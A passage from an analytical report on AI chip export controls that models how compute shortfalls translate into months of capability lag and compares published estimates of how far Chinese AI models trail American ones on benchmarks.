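| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention calculation | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when serving users | 0.67 | 0.93 |
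| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed at the smaller model size, so a laboratory that could train only that model would have rejected it. At the larger size, the extra compute almost disappeared. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as confirming their distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods, but neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline at either size, and the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank as the model grew. The experiment shows that a method's ranking can change with scale, but not how often a laboratory short of chips would discard a good idea.

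### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists describe questions like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for algorithmic research:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is the compute available for research and L is the researchers' labour. F combines the two into a single amount of research effort, and θ sets the overall scale. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. For F, Whitfill and Wu use

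F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so careful experimental design can make up for fewer experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly produce ideas that nobody has the chips to test.

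In an invented example, a developer starts with one unit of each input and γ is one half, so its research effort is 1. Its effort then changes as follows:

| Change | Substitutes (σ = 2) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the compute, same researchers | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| A tenth of the compute, same researchers | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Half the compute, twice the researchers | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Half the compute, ten times the researchers | 3.74 | 0.95 |

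If the controls halve a developer's compute and nothing else changes, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers makes little difference. It matters when the cut is severe or the developer hires more researchers to compensate. After a halving of compute, 1.7 times as many researchers would restore the original research effort if the two inputs are substitutes, but no number would be enough if they are complements.

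To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the developers used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ = 2.58 from the size of that response, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of their company's largest models. K is then the number of such experiments a developer can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for its own training runs. Because training runs grew quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without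 more experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Even the first version gives 0.89, just within the range for complements, when they calculate the price of compute differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

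Even if full-size experiments are essential, the harm to research depends on how the developer responds to the controls. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for its final run and 80 for research, enough for four full-size experiments. If the controls halve its compute and it shrinks everything in proportion, it has 10 units for the final run and 40 for research, so it can still run four experiments at the smaller scale. If it keeps the final run at 20 units to compete with the leaders, only 30 remain for research, enough for one and a half full-size experiments. The controls therefore harm research most at developers that try to keep up in model size.

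Knowing γ helps more than knowing σ in making a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the other two-thirds and γ is also two-thirds, halving compute reduces research effort by 35 to 40% for any σ between 0.5 and 2. The real loss could be larger, because an extra chip is worth more than its price to a company that can't buy as many as it wants.

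In this model, less effort does not slow progress by the same percentage forever. With φ below 1, a developer that has discovered less has easier discoveries left, so its rate of improvement recovers while its algorithms stay behind. In the long run, A is proportional to F^(λ/(1−φ)). Cunningham and colleagues put this exponent at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. A 37% loss of effort would then eventually leave the developer's algorithms 37% less efficient than they would have been, and its effective compute would be

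0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.31

of the unrestricted level, instead of the 0.5 that a simple estimate gives. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that the developer has to discover every method itself. A company that gets most of its methods from published work would lose much less.

### AI systems as researchers

Developers now use AI systems to write code and run experiments, and a developer with more compute can run more of these systems. Epoch AI points out that the gap in capability could therefore widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

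Suppose two developers each have 1,000 human researchers, and the leader has ten times the follower's compute. The leader's AI systems do the work of 1,000 more researchers and the follower's do the work of 100, so the leader has 1.8 times as much research labour. Both developers' models then improve until each chip does ten times as much research. The leader now has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers and the follower 2,000, a ratio of 5.5, although the leader still has ten times the compute.

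In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains so far were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Use of AI coding tools has grown very quickly since. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase could have started from almost nothing.

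Evidence on results is weaker. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with the company's Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that an influential study of early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

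They also calculate how strong the effect would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps find still better algorithms. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. With the exponent of 1 from above, the loop sustains itself if

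1 × r × 6.5 > 1, or r > 0.15

where r is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. A model one point better would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if AI made research four times as productive over that period, the increase was only 4^(1/16), or about 9% a point.

A lead can widen even when the loop's strength is well below that threshold. In the same model, if two developers are otherwise equal and learn nothing from each other, the ratio of their effective compute eventually equals the ratio of their training compute raised to the power 1/(1−s), where s = 6.5r is the strength of the loop. The fourfold figure gives s ≈ 0.56, so a twofold lead in training compute would in time become nearly a fivefold lead in effective compute. If the true productivity gain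 was 1.4-fold, the lead would grow to only about 2.2-fold. Both leads would be smaller if the follower could copy the leader's methods or use its models for research.

Newer papers have not settled how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model but notes that it could be a bottleneck. If compute and labour are complements, thousands of AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with skilled people can partly make up for a chip shortage today, but that advantage will fade as AI systems do more of the work, because research labour will then depend on chips too.

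## Converting a compute shortfall into months of capability delay

A developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute lags by as long as it takes to increase its effective compute sixteenfold, which is about a year at recent growth rates. Most mistakes in this calculation come from using the wrong compute ratio or growth rate.

### The basic formula

Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a follower. Both use the same algorithms, and both multiply their effective compute by G every year. If we call the leader's present effective compute 1, the follower has 1/k today and G^t/k after t years. It reaches the leader's present level when G^t/k = 1, so

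t = ln k / ln G

Here t is the follower's lag in years, whatever the cause. The follower reaches each level of capability t years after the leader did, and it never catches up because the leader keeps improving too.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts k at 16. Compute in leading training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and a cautious estimate of algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, so G is 5 × 3 = 15. The lag is then ln 16 / ln 15 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. With this G, each doubling of k adds about three months.

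The same ratio of 16 can also give 21 or 30 months, depending on the question:

| What grows | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | ln 16 / ln 15 | 12 months | When will the follower have a model as good as the leader's best today? |
| Compute only | ln 16 / ln 5 | 21 months | When will the follower have as much compute as the leader has today? |
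| Algorithms only | ln 16 / ln 3 | 30 months | When will a follower that gets no more chips have a model as good as the leader's best today? |

The 21 months are a lag in compute, and whatever part of them a policy causes is its compute delay.

The lag in capability is also 21 months if the follower has to discover every method itself and compute is all that limits its research. It then has the compute and algorithms that the leader had 21 months ago, so it follows the leader's whole path 21 months later. A follower that gets every new method immediately trails by 12 months. Most real developers should fall somewhere between 12 and 21 months, unless they can also train on the leader's models.

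The 30 months apply to a country that can't add any chips. On the day its supply stops, its capability matches what the leader had 12 months earlier, but it needs 30 months to reach the capability the leader has that day. These are the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps that scaling01 distinguishes. Thirty months may be too short, because some algorithmic gains appear only as compute grows. If a developer with a fixed stock of chips improves its algorithms by only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, as the small experiments with public methods suggest, it needs six to eleven years.

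### How much the inputs matter

Analysts disagree about k partly because they count different chips. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a discussion from October 2026, one speaker compares more than 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States with about one million in Chinese-designed chips. Chinese companies rent almost another million abroad. The host's worst case for the American advantage is ten to one, while Rhodium Group's figure for 2027 is six or seven to one.

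Estimates of G differ mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Each of the four columns below assumes a different rate, and all assume that compute grows 5-fold a year. The entries are lags in months.

| Compute ratio k | Algorithms 2× a year (G = 10) | 3× (G = 15) | 6× (G = 30) | 10× (G = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
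| 24 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Moderate changes to both inputs can therefore move the answer from 7 months (k = 8, G = 30) to 17 (k = 24, G = 10). That range is wide for a policy decision but much narrower than the disagreement about the inputs, because the formula uses their logarithms. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2x to 50x a year. For k = 16, the lag is 14 months at the low end and 6 at the high end. A country with a fixed stock of chips depends far more on algorithmic progress, and would need four years to make up the same shortfall at the low end and less than nine months at the high end.

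The analyst also has to choose a rate that fits the question. Catch-up rates often include distilled models, so using one in G and then subtracting months for distillation counts distillation's effect twice.

Two growth rates for compute are also easy to confuse. The 5-fold figure describes the largest training runs, which have grown quickly partly because developers used more chips for each run. Total stocks of chips grow more slowly. IFP forecasts that China's stock will roughly double in a year. If training runs can grow only as fast as the stock, G falls from 15 to 2 × 3 = 6, and a ratio of 16 means a lag of 19 months instead of 12. The ratio between leader and follower is the same, but both take longer to grow by a factor of 16.

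### Only part of the ratio comes from policy

The commonest error is to put the whole compute ratio into the formula and call the result the effect of the controls. American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even under free trade, because they have more money and more customers. The effect of a policy is the lag with the policy minus the lag without it. If k₁ is the ratio with controls and k₀ the ratio without them,

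capability delay = (ln k₁ − ln k₀) / ln G = ln(k₁/k₀) / ln G

In a hypothetical case, the ratio is 16 today and would have been 4 without controls. At G = 15, a ratio of 16 is a lag of about twelve months. The controls account for a factor of 16/4 = 4, or about six of those months, and the follower would have trailed by the other six anyway. Attributing all twelve months to the controls would overstate their effect by a factor of two.

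The same subtraction can be done with real estimates. The AI Futures Project estimates that compute is 60% more expensive under sanctions and that Chinese spending is a quarter of American spending. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is then 1.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the lag is about eight months. Lower spending accounts for six of those months and sanctions for two.

A second set of inputs gives a slightly larger effect. If compute would have followed the cloud companies' capital spending, at 7.5 to 1, and the actual ratio is 16 to 1, the controls account for a factor of 2.1, or a little over three months of delay. If Chinese developers got no methods from abroad, ln 5 would replace ln 15 in both calculations, raising the first result to about three and a half months and the second to about five and a half. All these estimates are too low if the controls also reduce what Chinese companies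 can spend. But if Rhodium's lower ratio is right, the second calculation shows no delay from the controls.

The same calculation works for leakage. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reports that TSMC breached the controls by making about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. If a million of these came from the breach, China would otherwise have had 1.8 million, so the breach gained China ln(2.8/1.8)/ln 15 ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months of capability. This is probably an upper limit, since some of the dies may not have been in working chips by then, and Huawei would have looked for other suppliers without the breach.

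An estimate in months of compute needs one more step. If the follower's physical compute grows by a factor g a year,

capability delay = compute delay × (ln g / ln G)

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models the November 2026 rule's effect on compute, though its title suggests a lead in capability. If Chinese compute doubles and algorithms improve 3-fold every year, a six-month compute delay sets capability back by only a little over two months. The capability delay would be longer if having fewer chips also slowed Chinese research.

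### Comparing the published estimates

IFP's estimate comes closest to the formula. As ChinaTalk reports it, IFP starts from the leading American laboratories' compute advantage of about 16 to 1, counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It infers from how capability has grown with compute in the past that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same figure, and adds that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would. These figures are consistent, since a ratio of 16 gives 13 months if G is about 13, and a factor of 4 then gives six and a half months.

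Thirteen months is China's predicted lag based on compute alone. We can't use it to work out how far China would trail without export controls, because the ratio of 16 includes the difference in money.

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have actually trailed by seven months on average. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, but other explanations also fit the arithmetic. At IFP's growth rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 4.5, which would be correct if the best Chinese developer concentrates its chips on a single model much more than its rivals do. The lag would also be seven months if effective compute grew more than 100-fold a year, but that is well above most estimates. One observed gap isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a more modest estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre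 for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

In 2024 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast a much longer delay of two to three years, with a tenfold cost penalty for China by 2027. With G at 15, a tenfold disadvantage produces a lag of only ten months. The lag would be 25 months if the follower's compute stood still and only its algorithms improved, at 3-fold a year. Chinese compute has kept growing, so the forecast is now mainly useful for showing how much the delay depends on the follower's own growth.

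Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the gaps in the chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. It shows no calculation, but it cites a study in which tighter restrictions give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With G at 15, the formula gives less than 11 months for a ratio of 11, just under Anthropic's range.

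To get further into the range, you have to assume that Chinese developers also lose access to American methods. A ratio of 11 then gives about 18 months, and 24 months requires a ratio of 25. Anthropic argues for something like this assumption, because it expects a lead in compute to become a lead in algorithms as developers run more experiments and use AI for research. But methods also spread through papers, published weights and people changing jobs, and none of Anthropic's proposals would stop that. The upper half of its range therefore looks like a best case. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers and accuses several of them of copying its models.

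The AI Futures Project expects the shortest lag. In its scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028, because China concentrates its chips and the leading American project has at most twice the compute of the Chinese one. A twofold difference in compute gives a lag of three months if both sides share their methods and five if they share none, which is close to the scenario's range. The AI Futures Project also thinks enforcement decides whether the United States has a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, or a strong lead that lasts until 2035 and beyond.

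| Estimate | What the months measure | Compared with | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, via ChinaTalk | China's lag from compute alone | The American leaders | Past relation between compute and capability | 13 months |
| Scharre (2024) | China's delay from restrictions | Access to advanced chips | Forecast of a cost penalty | 2 to 3 years |
| Anthropic | The American lead in 2028 under tighter policy | The best Chinese models | No calculation given | 12 to 24 months |
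| AI Futures Project | China's lag through 2028 under weak enforcement | The leading American project | Scenario | 3 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | China's compute delay by the end of 2028 | No rule on rented compute | Model of installed chips | 6 months |

Anthropic's and the AI Futures Project's estimates differ by a factor of four, but they could both be right because they describe different policies. Anthropic assumes that governments enforce the controls and stop distillation, while the AI Futures Project assumes that enforcement stays poor. The difference between the estimates doesn't measure the value of enforcement, because they also rest on different assumptions about how far China concentrates its chips.

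Reports from inside Chinese companies also give estimates of delay, but to particular products rather than to capability. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. According to Reuters, Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November 2026 and could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot needs twice as long because it has half the compute, customers would wait six months or more longer for its next model. The formula gives a capability delay of about three months at G = 15, since a model that arrives later can use better methods.

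### When the limit falls on the leaders

A leading developer has nobody to copy, so if a government caps its compute, its lag resembles that of a follower that has to discover every method itself. Halving the leader's compute once, then letting it grow at the old rate, delays the leader by ln 2 / ln 5 years, or about five months, rather than the three months that the basic formula gives at G = 15.

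A limit on growth has much larger effects. Whitfill and colleagues derive them for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress. λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

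If compute for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms settle into growing λ/β times as fast, measured in logarithms. Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute R. The growth rates are then related by

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of R

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the product is about 0.9. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that ε did not change over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

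Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to straight lines, and a single slope for both families explains about 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and tests. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests rather than measuring them directly, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

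The forecast uses OpenAI projections in which compute grows at about the historical pace until 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because systems reach any given task length later at that reliability, so more of the progress needed to reach it happens after compute growth slows.

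The forecast therefore also depends on what happens before 2028. If time horizons grow faster than they did from 2019 to 2025, some of these tasks will be within reach before compute growth slows, and the slowdown will not delay them. However, the lines for the two families flatten slightly at the largest sizes, and when Whitfill and colleagues allow for this, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

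The model assumes that only compute limits algorithmic research, so it rules out a future in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to do without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version that includes a growing number of human researchers, and in it halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%. But that version assumes that researchers can only moderately substitute for compute, and the evidence on this is weak.

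Whether the United States would also lose its lead over China depends on the form such a limit takes. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people expect, because each step in capability requires multiplying compute. In the basic formula, if the United States has 16 times China's compute, halving American compute lowers the ratio to 8 and shortens China's lag from 12 months to 9. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and suggests that concrete safety demands might affect the race by 1 or 2%. If that means 2% of American compute, the lead shrinks by less than three days.

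A permanent limit on the growth of American compute could end the American lead if Chinese compute grew faster. If American compute grew 3-fold a year and Chinese compute grew 5-fold, a 16-fold American advantage would disappear in about five and a half years. But IFP forecasts that Chinese compute will only double each year, in which case American developers could slow to that pace without reducing the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

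### Where the formula fails

The basic formula treats k as constant, but it rarely is. If the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year and the follower's only doubles, a ratio of 16 becomes 40 after a year. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability depends on the follower's growth rate. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, that time is 19 months at the start and 25 months a year later. Calculating how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability requires the leader's past growth rate instead. A published lag based on a single G doesn't show this difference.

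The ratio could also fall. Nick Brown, who studies chipmaking equipment at the Center for Technology and Statecraft, estimates in ChinaTalk's discussion that China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. These machines print the circuits on all but the most advanced chips. He thinks that at that rate China could approach or reach parity in making AI chips within a decade. A lag calculated from today's ratio is therefore a poor guide to the lag in 2035.

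The formula describes steady improvement, but a new training method can raise capability suddenly. How far a follower trails then depends on how long it takes to copy the method. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, with limited public information. More compute might have helped the team, but no one could have predicted the seven months from k and G.

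A new method can also change how developers use compute, which makes older growth rates unreliable. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Most long-run estimates of algorithmic progress are based on models trained mainly to predict text.

The formula estimates when the follower will have an equally good model, which is different from when it can run as many copies. If the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's chips and its stock doubles every year, it needs four years to run as many copies of that model as the leader can run today, or less if each copy comes to need less compute. Serving users also affects k, because a developer with few customers can use a larger share of its chips for training. Its disadvantage in training compute may therefore be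 much smaller than the gap in national chip totals.

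## Measuring the capability gap over time

The formulas predict how far a follower should trail. Analysts estimate how far Chinese models actually trail American ones by comparing test results, and their estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to eight months. The size of the lead matters beyond export controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

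### From test scores to months

Published estimates of the gap usually count the months since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best. To find that date, an analyst has to put all the models on one scale.

The scale is the hard part. Benchmarks, as AI researchers call their standard tests, tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a single one can't cover the whole period since 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, combines 41 of them. As scaling01 explains, the index gives each model a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. In the usual form of such a model,

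expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

D is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI chooses all these numbers together to fit the models' actual scores.

Models can be compared on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests. If a 2024 model has scores on both an old test and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new test is. A 2026 model with a score only on the new test can then be placed on the same scale as a 2023 model with a score only on the old one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use dates or compute figures, yet Ho and colleagues found that capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line over time.

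*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. How much capability a point represents depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points at the bottom of the scale may not mean the same as ten at the top. This is a much bigger problem for gaps in points than for gaps in months, because dating when the leader passed a given score only requires ranking the models correctly.

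Two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst also needs a rule for matching them. For example, scaling01 reports a five-month gap for Kimi K3, whose score in July 2026 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from those two releases gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on the timing of a single release, but they hide sudden changes.

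### What the measurements show

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by between four and 14 months over that period. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 points (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. OpenAI's models have gained about 14 points a year, so the gap of about ten points between K3 and Gemini 4 Argon represents nearly nine months of progress at that rate, although a newer Chinese model may have narrowed it.

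The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests using a simpler version of the same statistics, in which individual questions differ in difficulty but not in slope. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it helps that others have made similar measurements.

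Several of these concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyberattack tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Across all subjects, Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average.

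The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. In its method note, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be at least as high as the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. That is also more consistent with the average gap of eight index points, which equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

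| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight model on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Two open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 |
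| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives a much smaller gap because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weighting, and Kimi K3 is strong at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In July, the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index implied that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, while those on Epoch's index never crossed.

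*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. You can't compare these scores with July's, which were closer together, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. To convert the 18-point gap into months, you would need to know when an American model first scored 47 under the new method.

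Other published estimates express the gap as a percentage of a score. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found top Chinese models 3% behind on a test called LiveBench in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes a statement in Stanford University's AI Index that the gap has "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. These figures can be correct even if Chinese models are half a year behind, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to make up.

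### Release dates and completion dates

Almost all of these gaps run from one public release to another. But a developer may have used a model internally for months before releasing it. If followers release their models sooner after finishing them than leaders do, release dates make the gap look too small:

gap by completion = gap by release + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

One pair of models in Epoch's table shows how much the choice between announcement and release dates can matter. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B on 25 July 2025. The two models score 146.8 and 145.3 on the index, and their margins of error overlap almost completely, so it is reasonable to treat them as equal. Alibaba was 100 days (3.3 months) behind if we count from o3's release, and 217 days (7.1 months) behind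 if we count from its announcement.

The announcement shows that OpenAI had a working version of o3 in December, but the company may have improved it before April. Alibaba must also have finished its model some time before releasing it. If Alibaba waited a month, the gap between completion dates falls from 7.1 months to about six, which is still nearly twice the gap between release dates.

The measured gap depends partly on when a model is counted as available. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. The choice between these dates can shift the date of the advance by up to three and a half months. scaling01 uses 7 April, and suggests that more thorough safety testing by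 American developers could add another month to the gap.

A constant waiting time before release shifts the whole series by the same amount and does not change its trend. But if American developers start holding models back for longer, the trend becomes misleading, because the measured gap shrinks even if Chinese developers have not gained any ground. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success. That explanation is most plausible for comparisons with the newest American models. It affects the five-month figure less, because that figure is measured from models that OpenAI released in February and March.

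### Tuned tests and easy tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests use questions that are not public. Scores on well-known tests can be too high if a developer trains on similar questions, or if the questions themselves are in the training data.

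| Test | Questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% |

Tuning can't account for all six months. CAISI also found a wide gap on public cyber challenges, where DeepSeek scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. Those challenges may measure something DeepSeek is worse at, and DeepSeek had an obvious reason to publish the comparisons that suited it. American developers tune their models to popular tests too, so only the difference in tuning distorts the gap. Specialisation also distorts it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that the main GLM models handle only text, which helps Z.ai get competitive scores with a narrower product.

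Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2, a follower at 140 index points scores 50% and a leader at 150 scores 88%. After both gain 15 index points, they score 95% and 99%. The difference in scores falls from 38 percentage points to four, although the follower is still ten index points behind.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview look much like this. The models average 97.3% and 97.4%, respectively, on three mathematics tests, but 34% and 68% on PortBench and two cyber tests. A simple average over all subjects therefore understates the difference. Indexes like Epoch's are less prone to this problem because they account for each test's difficulty, but they still need enough hard tests to tell the leading models apart.

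Some testing errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to maximize their performance. These errors seem small compared with the six-month difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's.

### Few releases and uncertain scores

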